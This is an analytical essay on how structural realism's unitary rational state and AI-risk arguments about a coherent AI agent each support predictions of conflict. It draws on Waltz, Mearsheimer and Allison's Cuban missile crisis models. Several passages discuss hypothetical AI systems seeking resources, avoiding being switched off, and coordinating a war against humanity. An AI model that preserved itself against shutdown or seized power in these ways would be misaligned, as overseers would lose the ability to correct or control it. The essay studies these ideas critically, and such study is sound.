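# The unitary rational state and the coherent AI agent as assumptions in predictions of conflict

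## What the two assumptions say and why they are compared

A unitary actor is a state or other system that an analyst treats as if it had one set of aims and made one decision at a time. Scholars of international relations routinely treat states this way, and so do people who say "Moscow fears" or "Washington has decided" in everyday speech. Writers on artificial intelligence make a similar assumption when they ask what an advanced AI system would want.

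Two well-known predictions of conflict depend, or seem to depend, on treating the actor as a single agent with coherent goals. Structural realists, a school of international relations theorists, predict that states with no authority above them will come to fear one another and compete, even if none of them is aggressive. Many writers on AI risk predict that advanced AI systems with almost any goal will tend to gather resources and keep themselves running, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Critics of both predictions reply that no such actor exists. They say that governments consist of quarrelling offices, and that a trained neural network may be a collection of habits with no settled goal.

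### The two predictions

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements, not disorder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes the result as a self-help system, in which each state is responsible for its own survival. Suppose two states want only to be left alone. Each can count the other's tanks but cannot see its intentions, which may change with the next government, and no higher authority will protect a state that guesses wrong. The first state therefore arms as a precaution. The second cannot tell whether the new weapons are a precaution or preparation for an attack, so it arms too, which gives the first more reason for fear than it had at the start.

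*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives a short version of this reasoning, in which states without a central authority above them compete to protect themselves, even if none of them wants to dominate. The classic example is Thucydides' account of the war between Athens and Sparta. He thought the real cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused among the Spartans, and he gave less weight to the incidents that set the war off. Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer are the best-known modern theorists of the idea.

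The prediction about AI starts from the idea that some things are useful for many different goals. An AI system managing a company's supply chain could make it more efficient if it had more computing power, had more money and was not switched off. These would help just as much if its task were curing a disease. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which uses the supply chain case, defines power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources whatever the goals are, and adds that the AI need not "want" power in a human sense. Crawford (2023) traces the idea to Steve Omohundro, who proposed in 2008 that AI would have such drives, and to Nick Bostrom, who called them instrumental goals in 2012.

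*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a small experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek, giving them points only for hiding or finding. The hiding agents learned to grab movable blocks and lock them into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. Agents can evidently learn to control objects without being rewarded for it. It is unclear whether these agents worked out that blocks would be useful, since a learned rule such as "if a block is within reach, take it" would produce much the same behavior.

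The realist argument requires at least two actors that fear each other, whereas the AI argument could apply to a single agent with no rivals. The realist argument also usually assumes that actors want to survive, while in the AI argument the interest in survival follows from the agent's other goals.

### What they leave out and what they put back

Both predictions are appealing largely because they are supposed to work without knowledge of intentions, on the assumption that the situation alone determines what an actor will do. A forecaster cannot know what a foreign government intends, let alone what a machine that nobody has built yet will intend.

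Both predictions assume more than they appear to, because they still depend on some assumptions about aims. Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Mearsheimer's whole theory rests on an implicit assumption that national survival is an absolute goal of states. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that using the prediction similarly requires well-motivated assumptions about which aims an AI agent is likely to have and what it would lose or risk by seeking power over humanity.

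More basically, being uncertain about an agent's intentions assumes that it has intentions. Carlsmith (2021) makes this assumption explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His argument concerns intelligent agents with problematic objectives, and he includes a separate premise that it will become possible to build sufficiently agentic systems.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) splits Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom treats the second as following from the first. Thorstad offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away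 with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also mentions in passing that many arguments from usefulness to pursuit assume that AI systems are well modelled as having and optimizing goals, but he sets this difficulty aside.

A similar difficulty arises with states. Security would serve nearly any aim a government could have, but to conclude that a state will pursue it, one has to suppose that something in the state registers the threat, weighs it and directs the rest of the state accordingly. In both cases, people usually assume a unified agent in order to move from what would be useful to what will be done.

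### Preference, utility and expected utility

Decision theory has an exact version of the unified agent. An agent prefers option x to option y if it would take x over y. If the agent has a preference between every pair of options in a list, and these preferences never run in a circle, then we can give each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. These numbers form a utility function. It summarizes the agent's preferences and need not measure pleasure or any other feeling.

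Where outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that chooses as if it assigned each possible outcome a fixed utility, weighted those utilities by how likely each option made each outcome, and picked the option with the highest total.

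Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* illustrates the rule with two parties, A and B, who dispute a pot of resources of size 1. War would destroy 20 per cent of the pot and give the winner the rest. A has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to A. A will keep the peace if it already holds 0.45 of the pot, and will fight if it holds only 0.3.

The calculation treats equal slices of the pot as equally valuable. Suppose instead that A is cautious and its utility is the square root of its share. War is then worth 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45, while a secure share of 0.3 is worth √0.3, or about 0.55. A now stays at peace, though its army and its odds of winning haven't changed. A forecaster who does this kind of calculation has therefore assumed something about A's aims, even if only that A is indifferent to risk.

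### Four components of unity

The word "unified" covers several properties, and an argument may need some of them and not others.

- A single decision: at any given moment the system settles on one course, and its parts carry that course out.
- Stable aims: what the system pursues here and now, it also pursues next year and in other settings.
- Consistent preferences: its rankings fit together without running in a circle.
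- Planning by consequences: it picks actions by forecasting what they will lead to.

A state can keep to a consistent policy even when its leaders don't share an aim. A finance minister might back an alliance for the trade it brings and a defence minister for the bases, while the foreign minister detests it but has never found a majority for leaving. The alliance could last thirty years and look from abroad like the fixed purpose of one mind, though the ministers share no aim and two of them might drop it tomorrow for opposite reasons.

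The reverse case can arise with only one person. A tenant compares three flats on rent, size and commute, and prefers whichever flat in a pair is better on two of the three.

| Flat | Rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a tenant compares flats on rent, size and commute, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of these. Flat A beats flat B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and commute, and C beats A on size and commute. The tenant is one person who applies one rule and has a definite preference between each pair, but the preferences are cyclic. No utility function fits them, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

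A system can have all the other properties without planning. A thermostat does one thing at a time, keeps the same target all winter and never acts inconsistently, but it doesn't forecast anything. A state can also plan without keeping the same goals, because a newly elected government may plan carefully for the opposite of what its predecessor wanted.

With AI systems, one must first decide what counts as a single agent. A language model consists of weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned, and many copies can run from the same weights at once under different instructions. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, written by a reader with a background in social science and national security, questions whether such copies would form one agent, since identical twins do not automatically cooperate. In the discussion that follows the review, the reviewer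 adds that an agent whose goal is to watch a film has to stay alive for it, whereas an agent whose goal is that the film be watched may not. Having the same weights does not determine which kind of goal the copies have. They may end up competing for the same machines if each aims at its own continued running, but they have a reason to work together if they all aim at the same state of the world.

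### Being unified and behaving as if unified

Few people who model the state as a unitary actor believe that it is one. Wikipedia's *Realism (international relations)* notes that states are usually compared to billiard balls or black boxes, to convey that what happens inside them is of secondary importance in realist models. Saying that an agent is unified means that it contains a set of aims that produce its choices. A weaker claim is that the agent behaves as if it were unified, which describes only the pattern of its choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* relies on this weaker claim when it does not require wanting "in a human sense", and so does the definition of an expected utility maximizer given above.

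The weaker, as-if claim is easier to defend and often sufficient, since a neighbour facing the cabinet's alliance has to deal with it however the ministers voted. But an as-if description is reliable only for the range of cases it is based on. If a new threat made the alliance costly for trade and more valuable for defence, a truly unified government would weigh the two and act. The cabinet might split, and nothing in its thirty years of steady conduct would have shown that this could happen.

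Both predictions concern such conditions, namely a looming great-power war or an AI system with far more power than any before it. Anyone who falls back on the as-if claim must therefore still explain why the pattern should hold there. One possible reason is that competition among states, or the training of networks, weeds out whatever fails to act in a unified way, but that is a further claim that would need its own evidence.

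### Who has drawn the comparison

*The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) quotes the view that realism needs only anarchy and that "it does not matter what kind of political units make up the system". If so, a theorist could in principle replace the states with AI systems. *Alignment*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, includes a review question about which assumption of structural realism could apply to AI. The model answer is that AI systems, like states, could aim to preserve themselves where no higher authority is guaranteed to protect them.

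Goldstein goes furthest, placing his analysis of war between humans and AI in the realist tradition, leaving out competition among interest groups inside states, and assuming that the parties will mostly act rationally. His AI side might be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union or government of AI systems that differ from each other. He expects the structure of these agents to matter less than the structure of the game they are playing. He acknowledges that a war effort requires some collective decision-making, and suggests that AI systems could manage it through online polls, pooled digital funds and sanctions on those that do not comply. These proposals address how the group might reach a single decision, but leave open whether its preferences would then be consistent.

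The semi-outsider review appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. It responded to the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone. The reviewer asked why anyone should assume that an AI's drives would be boundless and coherent. Also on LessWrong, another reader of the book suggested examining its arguments in light of realism. This reader asked how closely the order among emerging superintelligences would resemble the anarchic order among states, what the weaknesses of the realist school are, and whether those weaknesses apply to AIs.

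The review conflates two of the possible weaknesses, having several aims and lacking unity. Its writer is hostile to the mosquitoes in the back yard and could wipe them out with pesticide, but does not, because the spray would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. This is a case of several aims, which even a perfectly unified agent can have; a utility function that gives weight to both mosquitoes and butterflies yields the same restraint. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is another such case. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to cases like these, which the review quotes: a large mixture of preferences is likely to include at least one that is open-ended, and then the mixture as a whole can never be fully satisfied. The reviewer also observes that conflicting drives in people often end in deadlock and leave the status quo in place, which is a case of disunity. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer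 does not apply to it, because it presupposes an agent that has already combined its preferences into one overall ranking.

Whether a weakness of this second sort defeats an argument depends on the argument. To test one, we can find the step that uses unity, weaken the component of unity it relies on, and see whether the conclusion still follows. We can try this on Goldstein's example by dividing A into an army that puts the chance of victory at 50 per cent and a treasury that puts it at 30 per cent. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to the army and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the treasury. If A holds 0.3 of the pot, the army prefers war and the treasury prefers peace, and we cannot predict what A will do until someone specifies who decides. If A holds only 0.2, both prefer war, so the division does not change the prediction.

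## How structural realism derives rivalry from anarchy

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave structural realism its standard form, and John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) developed a more pessimistic version. Both books draw large conclusions from a few premises. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* compare this method with that of Thomas Hobbes, who drew his conclusions about political society from a few plausible claims about people who want to survive and are unsure of one another's motives.

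### Waltz: from survival to balances of power

Waltz treats states as unitary actors that want at least to survive. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, lays out the reasoning that follows, which runs roughly like this:

1. States want to survive, which means keeping their sovereignty.
2. No authority above them will protect them, so each has to look after itself.
3. Safety depends on strength relative to others, so states react when a rival's share of power grows. They build up their own forces or form an alliance with others who feel threatened.
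4. Balances of power therefore keep forming, and a state that tries to dominate the rest usually runs into a coalition.

The premise about survival assumes stable aims, because the wish to survive has to outlast changes of government, but survival need not be the only aim. Self-help, as a description of a state's situation, assumes no component of unity. It means only that the state's protection would have to come from the state itself. Predicting that a state will actually provide for its own defence does require assuming a single decision, because some people have to raise the taxes and others have to train the soldiers.

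Balancing depends on stronger assumptions about the state. A threatened state could instead join the dangerous power for a share of the spoils, which realists call bandwagoning, but its new partner would take a larger share and become even more dangerous. A state that deliberately rejects bandwagoning is planning by consequences, and its army and diplomats must follow the same decision. Consistent preferences matter less. As long as a state ranks survival above everything else, its preferences among lesser aims could be circular without affecting what it does when survival is at stake. Consistency matters again if several policies would each protect the state and it has to choose among them.

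The claim that balances of power recur is about the whole system, and it doesn't require states to be more unified than balancing itself does. It can hold even if some states fail to balance, as long as enough others do.

Waltz thought that states should want an "appropriate amount of power" and that a state that accumulates too much provokes opposition. He also thought that states had seldom gained from war since 1789. Mearsheimer points out that if great powers followed this advice almost all the time, there would be little conflict among them. In Waltz's theory, therefore, much of the violence must come from states that act unwisely.

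### Whether Waltz needs rational states

Waltz denied that he had assumed otherwise. "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality," he wrote, and in the book the same sentence also waives constancy of will. He meant that not all the actors had to be rational, though some could be. In this report's terms, he dropped the requirement that every state plan by consequences or have stable aims. He relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise while others decline.

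*Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Keohane's introduction to a 1986 volume of debate about Waltz, traces three realist assumptions back to Thucydides: states are the key units, they seek power as an end or as a means, and they behave in broadly rational ways that outsiders can therefore understand. Keohane's objection to Waltz concerns the third assumption. Anarchy and the distribution of power describe a state's circumstances, but to predict what the state will do, an analyst must also assume that it responds to them sensibly. Without that assumption, the growth of Athenian power is compatible with a Spartan attack, a Spartan surrender, or no Spartan response at all.

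Waltz answered that his theory was meant to explain international outcomes, such as the recurrence of balances of power or the greater stability of a system with two great powers, and that explaining what particular states do required a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer replies that the great powers largely produce these outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour is unlikely to predict the outcomes.

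This reply is too strong as a general rule. An insurer can forecast next year's fires quite well without knowing whose house will burn because it covers thousands of houses, but there are rarely more than a few great powers. Suppose three states face an aggressor and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of joining a coalition against it. If any two of them can stop the aggressor, a sufficient coalition forms about 90 per cent of the time. If all three must join, it forms only 51 per cent of the time. Waltz's prediction can therefore hold even if some states act foolishly, provided the others can stop the aggressor without them, but Keohane's problem remains when they cannot.

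Mearsheimer also objects that Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, which was unwise by Waltz's reasoning. On this account, states often pursue misguided policies because a powerful interest group or an individual with a bad idea gets too much influence at home. If so, the world is more competitive than Waltz describes. A critic who shows that states are disunited has therefore not shown that they are more peaceful, and may have shown that they are less so.

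### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer's own derivation, in the 2001 book, puts the rationality back. It rests on five assumptions:

1. There is no authority above states.
2. Great powers have some capacity to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival, meaning territorial integrity and control over domestic politics, is the primary goal of great powers.
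5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings, think strategically about how to survive in them, and consider the long term as well as the short.

A rational state in this sense can still make terrible mistakes. In the 2009 article, Mearsheimer acknowledges that such states often have to guess, because they lack information and their rivals have reasons to bluff. He distinguishes an unlucky guess from foolishness, in which a state ignores relevant information or focuses on irrelevant information.

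Mearsheimer argues that these assumptions lead to three patterns of behaviour: fear, self-help and the pursuit of power. States fear each other because any of them can attack and may want to, and there is nobody to call for help. Fear and anarchy together lead states to rely on themselves, because an ally may not be there when it matters. If the strongest state is the safest, a rational state will also look for chances to gain on its rivals. Ideally it will become a regional hegemon, a state that dominates all the others in its part of the world. He thinks no state can dominate the whole globe, because that would mean projecting force across oceans.

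| Step | Assumptions it draws on | Components of unity it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Anarchy, capacity to attack, uncertainty, survival | Stable aims |
| Self-help | Fear, anarchy | Stable aims, a single decision |
| Pursuit of power | All five | All four components |

A state that pursues power needs consistent preferences because it must consistently weigh each further gain in security against what it must give up. It must also plan over decades, whereas balancing against a visible threat might require planning only a few years ahead. Mearsheimer's more pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on assuming that states are a good deal more unified than Waltz needs them to be.

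Fear also depends on a shared estimate of the danger, which the four components cover only indirectly. The fearful state has to notice a threat and care about it, but the state it fears does not have to be unified at all. Waltz writes in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that under anarchy no state can count on its present friends to stay friendly. A neighbour whose aims change with every election, or whose generals and ministers want different things, gives more cause for this worry than a neighbour with one settled purpose. Since every state both fears others and is feared by them, disunity gives states more to be afraid of and also makes them less able to respond.

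### Removing one premise at a time

Three of the five assumptions (anarchy, the ability to attack, and uncertainty about intentions) have little to do with what a state wants or how it reasons. Without anarchy, a frightened state could rely on an enforced guarantee. If no state could attack, none would need to worry about the others' intentions. If states were certain of each other's intentions, one with a friendly neighbour could disarm, and one with a hostile neighbour would arm because of that hostility. Rivalry would then depend on what states intend, contrary to the realist claim that it arises whatever they intend.

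The assumption that a state is unitary becomes a problem when the state cannot form a single estimate of what its rival will do. Suppose an unprepared state would lose 100 units in an attack, and could prevent the whole loss by spending 10 on arms. It should arm if it puts the chance of attack above 10 per cent. If its general staff puts the chance at 30 per cent and its foreign ministry at 5 per cent, the generals will want to arm and the diplomats won't, and the five assumptions don't determine who prevails.

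Mearsheimer holds that states worried about survival must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals. This would settle a disagreement between the two offices over how likely a danger is, because both would vote for arms whether they put the chance at 5 or 30 per cent. But it works only if they have the same worst case in mind. If the generals most fear a surprise attack on an unarmed country, and the diplomats most fear an arms race that ends in a war nobody wanted, both can reason from the worst case and still give opposite advice.

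The derivation also breaks down when the state's survival and its rulers' survival require different policies. Waltz gives a famous example. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, said that his party would have lost the next election if he had called in 1935 for rearmament against Germany. Rearmament would have made Britain safer from a visible threat, but the derivation has no premise about parties and so leaves out this electoral risk. Later realists call this kind of failure underbalancing. Some rulers have an even weaker interest in their state's independence. Slenzok, the critic of Mearsheimer cited above, mentions the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which relied on Soviet domination to stay in power, and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, who depends on Russia today.

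A gap between rulers and state can produce too little rivalry, as in Baldwin's case, or too much. In the same article, Waltz describes the democratic pluralism of Germany before 1914 as an underlying cause of the First World War, because the government responded to domestic interests with policies that were bound to frighten both Britain and Russia. Predicting the direction of the error therefore requires knowing who holds power at home and what they want, which is the information realists hoped to do without.

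The reactive part of the theory depends less than one might expect on states planning by consequences. Two states that never forecast anything could each follow a standing rule to hold 10 per cent more weapons than the other held the year before. If both start with 100, they will each have 110 after one year, 121 after two and about 133 after three. They will be in an arms race even though neither plans ahead. But they will not bid for regional hegemony, because that means giving up something now for a position that might benefit them decades later, and no rule about last year's weapons will lead them to do that.

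### *How States Think* and rationality without expected utility

Mearsheimer returned to the rationality assumption in *How States Think* (2023), written with the political scientist Sebastian Rosato. The book rejects expected utility, the probability-weighted sum described earlier, as the standard for rational foreign policy. Mearsheimer and Rosato regard uncertainty as the defining feature of international politics. They use the word as the economist Frank Knight did, for situations where the odds are unknown, as distinct from risk, where the odds are known, as in rolling dice. A government doesn't know the probability that its neighbour will attack in ten years, so it cannot calculate the sum.

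*How States Think* instead calls a decision rational if it rests on credible theories about how the world works and comes out of a deliberative process, according to the Cato Institute's notice for a talk Mearsheimer gave on the book. By this test, most states are rational most of the time, although they do not always succeed. The New York Journal of Books review stresses that the book judges a policy by how a government arrived at it, however badly it turned out. The book therefore rates Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as more rational than the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

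Their definition changes which kinds of unity a rational state must have. The state no longer needs consistent preferences in the decision theorist's sense. It must still plan by consequences, but only in the looser sense of relying on a theory about which actions lead to which outcomes. Ministers may disagree while they deliberate, so long as they reach a single decision. This is a more believable picture of a government than a utility function, and it avoids the easy objection that no cabinet has ever calculated a utility function.

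This definition also makes the word "rational" less informative about what a state will do, because two credible theories can recommend opposite policies. One government might conclude from deterrence theory that it should arm, another might conclude from a theory of arms spirals that it should not, and both would count as rational. A review for the Independent Institute observes that the book is not rooted in realism. This matters because a state that reasons its way to spreading democracy could count as rational without ever having gone from fear to self-help to power. If most states are rational in this sense, their rationality does not close Keohane's gap between circumstances and behaviour.

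To find out whether a government deliberated, a historian has to learn who attended the meetings and whether anyone could object. That means opening the black box that structural realists wanted to leave shut. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* says that the book surveys a number of cases. Such cases can show that a decision with a bad reputation was better reasoned than people think, but they cannot show that states are rational "most of the time", because the share of rational decisions among them depends on which cases the author picked.

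Readers have differed over how plausible the conclusion is. Roberts (2023), reviewing the book for *The Political Quarterly*, calls it a commonsense proposition that many observers, particularly historians, would readily accept. Anatol Lieven, who introduced Mearsheimer in The American Conservative's published discussion of the book, found the title interesting because he thought they had both often felt that many recent foreign policy decisions were profoundly irrational. The two reactions are compatible if Lieven was judging the merits of the decisions and Roberts the way governments reach them.

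Mearsheimer and Rosato also require rational states to rank survival first among their goals. Slenzok considers it very bold to include this in the definition of rationality. Suppose a poor country debates for a year whether to join a richer neighbour, then votes to do so. It has deliberated, and its theory that people would live better after the merger may well be credible, but its decision is still irrational under the requirement to put survival first.

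### Slenzok's critique and the realist reply

Slenzok (2025) examines the whole of Mearsheimer's derivation and concludes that its assumptions are either untenable or too weak to support hegemony-seeking. Some of his objections do not concern the unity of the state and are best considered separately.

One problem with the argument is that Mearsheimer treats the benefits of hegemony as sufficient reason to bid for it. Of the five bids he discusses, four failed, usually with ruinous results for the states that made them. Only the United States succeeded, against exceptionally weak regional competitors. A perfectly unified state that cared only about survival could decide from this record not to make a bid.

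Slenzok argues that security, like other goods, has diminishing marginal utility, so the more a state has, the less it will spend to get more. A state that valued every percentage point of safety equally would spend eighteen times as much to raise its chance of surviving the century from 90 to 99 per cent as to raise it from 99 to 99.5. Mearsheimer's prediction of endless competition requires states that will spend almost anything on either improvement. Slenzok suggests that rational leaders might be content to be as secure as a regional power such as Turkey and spend the rest of their money on other things. Such a state would be balancing several aims, which a unified agent can do.

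Slenzok is less convincing on uncertainty. He argues against Mearsheimer that if other states' preferences are unknowable, strategic thinking is impossible, and that if they are knowable, peaceful states can signal that they are peaceful. But a state can know something about a rival's present aims and very little about its future ones. A sincere signal from one government does not bind the next, which was Waltz's point about friends and enemies. Drawing on the political scientist Shiping Tang, Slenzok does establish that uncertainty alone does not justify assuming the worst. The worst-case assumption is a further premise, and Slenzok thinks it rests on the absolute value that Mearsheimer puts on survival.

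The objections that do concern unity begin with whose survival is at stake. Leaders seldom die when their country loses a war, and taxpayers and conscripts bear most of the burden. Elected leaders have reason to look no further than the next election, and dictators usually cannot legally pass their office to their heirs, so the state's safety in fifty years may matter little to either. Voters have almost no incentive to study foreign policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Slenzok concludes that analysts should ask which groups gain from a policy instead of treating the national interest as a single interest. He notes that Mearsheimer did this himself when he and Stephen Walt attributed American policy in the Middle East to the influence of a domestic lobby.

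Mearsheimer and Rosato, both realists, answer that people depend on their social groups to stay alive and build states to protect those groups, so that "political entities exist in order to exist" and cannot merge as companies do. This explains why citizens might care about national survival, but not why their rulers would act on that concern if they would lose office by doing so, as Baldwin expected he would.

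Mearsheimer gives a better reply in his 2009 article. He says that realists who assume rationality accept that domestic politics almost always influences foreign policy, and claim only that it seldom makes a state act against balance-of-power logic. Nationalism was a large part of Otto von Bismarck's motive for the three wars he fought between 1864 and 1870, but the wars also made strategic sense, because they created a Germany more powerful than Prussia had been. The theory can survive a number of exceptions on these terms, as every social theory has to.

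Mearsheimer does not say how many exceptions would be too many, and he admits that nobody can put precise numbers on it. Bismarck is also a convenient example, since a realist would have predicted the same result whether he was following strategy or nationalism. Cases like Britain's in 1935 are more informative because the two called for different actions.

The most useful point in realism's defence comes from Slenzok, who grants that a state whose existence is in danger will behave more like a unitary actor, because the threat gives its quarrelling parts a common interest. A realist could accept this and limit the theory to states under serious threat. But Mearsheimer wrote the theory for great powers, and Slenzok points out that the United States, Russia and China have very little to fear from invasion. A realist may answer that they are safe because they pursued power for so long. Even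 if that is true, a state that has become safe no longer faces the threat that was supposed to unite it.

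## Decisions inside governments: bureaucratic politics and collective choice

If danger makes a government behave more like a unitary actor, the effect should have been strong in October 1962. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet troops were secretly installing nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy spent a week debating the response with a group of advisers called the ExCom, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

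The political scientist Graham Allison wrote an article about the Cuban missile crisis in 1969 and a book in 1971. He chose the crisis partly because the usual picture of the state as a single rational chooser should work best when a small group is deciding under an ultimate threat. In *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) re-examined the crisis using Soviet files and Kennedy's secret tape recordings. They acknowledged that the new evidence proved several of the original explanations wrong, but they kept the book's three original models.

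### Allison's three models

Most people explain foreign policy by looking for a purpose, which Allison called the rational actor model. An analyst who uses it treats the government as a unitary actor with a single estimate of what each option would lead to, and looks for the goal that the action would have served best. This assumes all four components of unity. It also makes explanation rather easy, because an analyst who can choose the goal after seeing the action can nearly always find one that fits.

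In the organizational model, large organizations do the work of government, such as flying planes and installing missiles, and they can do it reliably only if their members have rehearsed it. Allison compared this to American football, where the quarterback calls a play that the team has already practised. Leaders choose among the available routines and can seldom change them quickly. In 1914, Tsar Nicholas II could order full mobilization or none, because the Russian army had no working procedure for partial mobilization. On this view, the best forecast is that a government will keep doing roughly what its organizations have been doing.

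In the bureaucratic politics model, the officials at the top of those organizations share power, see different sides of an issue and bargain with one another, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen. E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* points out that Allison moves the rational actor down a level, so that senior officials compete inside the executive branch much as Waltz's states compete in the world. The observation is fair, but the move changes what one can predict, because each official may pursue a steady aim while the government as a whole has none.

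Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon in the 1960s, explained more fully in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) how an official's post shapes his opinions. He thought that every organization has an "essence", which is its dominant group's view of what the organization's missions and equipment should be. Officials also want to protect its budget, morale and freedom from outside control. They need not be cynical about this, since an officer who has flown bombers for thirty years, among colleagues who did the same, may sincerely believe that bombers keep the country safe. When Congress investigated the B-36 bomber in 1949, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security and the secretary of the Air Force praised its reach, as their jobs would lead one to expect.

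Halperin's main example was the 1967 American decision on missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large system against Soviet missiles, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted none. In a speech that September, McNamara explained why a large system would be futile against the Soviet Union, and near the end he announced a small one against China. Halperin interpreted the small system as a compromise that spared President Lyndon Johnson an open break with either McNamara or the Joint Chiefs, whereas a rational-actor analyst would look for a Chinese threat big enough to justify the expense.

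### The timing of the U-2 flight

No U-2 flew over western Cuba between early September and 14 October, although refugees kept reporting missiles. The timing of the discovery gave Kennedy a week to think before most of the missiles were ready to fire.

A rational-actor analyst can explain the gap in U-2 flights over western Cuba as a sensible decision to give up some coverage rather than risk losing all of it. On 9 September the Chinese shot down a U-2 on loan to the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and Soviet crews were setting up anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba. Losing another plane might have turned world opinion against the flights and ended them. The committee that directed the flights met the next day and decided to keep the planes away from western Cuba.

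Allison's organizational explanation focuses on procedure. A CIA agent saw the rear end of a strategic missile on 12 September, but such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On 4 October the committee decided to send a plane over western Cuba after all, and the CIA and the Air Force then argued over whose pilot should fly it. The Air Force won, but its pilots had to learn to fly the CIA's specially modified planes, and the photographs were taken ten days after the decision.

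The bureaucratic politics explanation centers on John McCone, the director of the CIA. In August he told Kennedy that he suspected the Soviets of preparing to send missiles, and Kennedy took this as the suspicion of a hawk. McCone then went to the Riviera for a month's honeymoon and sent his deputy repeated telegrams. The deputy knew the president had received the idea coldly, and was reluctant to pass the telegrams on outside the agency. Meanwhile, Kennedy was telling voters that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba, so anyone who pressed for a risky flight was also seeking to prove the president wrong. The committee changed its mind only after McCone came home.

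Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, examined the same dates and attributed only five of the ten days of delay to the quarrel. He attributed the rest to bad weather and an engine failure on 9 October, though the engine failure is doubtful because Allison's sources were intelligence officers who were speculating. Krasner also thought that the committee's caution in September had served the president's own policy, and noted that it consulted him before the decision of 4 October. Max Holland, who studied the declassified record for a 2005 article on this "photo gap", likewise blamed it mainly on senior officials' fear of losing a plane. The quarrel over pilots therefore explains only a few days of the gap, which lasted more than five weeks.

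### The uncamouflaged missile sites

The Soviet side of the crisis gives the organizational model better support. Soviet crews shipped and unloaded the missiles so secretly that American intelligence missed them, but then built launch sites that were easy to recognize from the air. It is hard to think of one goal that both actions would serve. If Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles so that he could trade them for concessions over Berlin, he had no reason to disguise the troops as civilians.

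Allison and Zelikow's explanation is that different organizations handled the shipping and the construction. A special unit of the Soviet General Staff planned the shipping with the intelligence agencies. The missile regiments then built the sites according to their standard procedures, which did not include camouflage because they had never camouflaged construction work at home. They also had orders to be ready by early November, and working under nets in the tropical heat would have slowed them down. The crews followed standard practice in other ways too. They did not protect the launchers against attack because no Soviet missile site had such protection, and they brought spare missiles because launchers in the western Soviet Union had them. An American who assumed these choices were deliberate could have read both as signs of a planned first strike.

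Cuba's terrain only partly explains why the missile sites were visible. General Anatoli Gribkov, whom the General Staff sent to inspect the work, later said that the island's thin, humid woods could never have hidden them. But within days of Kennedy's speech, the crews had put up netting and plastic sheeting and painted patterns on the canvas covers, and Kennedy wondered aloud whether the United States might have missed the missiles if the crews had done this earlier.

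Khrushchev had made sure that the anti-aircraft missiles reached Cuba first, to protect the island from U-2 flights. On 14 October their crews saw a U-2 overhead and did nothing, apparently because their standing orders let them fire only if attacked. By 18 October the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, suspected that the Americans had discovered the missiles. That same day the Soviet foreign minister met Kennedy and reported to Moscow that the Cuban situation was "completely satisfactory". Allison and Zelikow found no evidence that anyone in Cuba had told Moscow of the suspicion, and they think the officers may have kept quiet to save their careers. This guess belongs to the bureaucratic politics model because it explains the silence by what particular officials stood to lose.

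In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified more files on the operation. Radchenko and Zubok (2023) used them in *Blundering on the brink*, a new history of the crisis. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, credits the historians with showing that the operation was not meticulously planned. An extract in Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink* describes Igor Statsenko, the commander of the missile division, flying over Cuba by helicopter in July 1962 and seeing that there were not enough palm trees. Vandenbroeck's online account of the same flight adds that the trees covered only one-sixteenth of the ground and that the officers' warning never reached Khrushchev.

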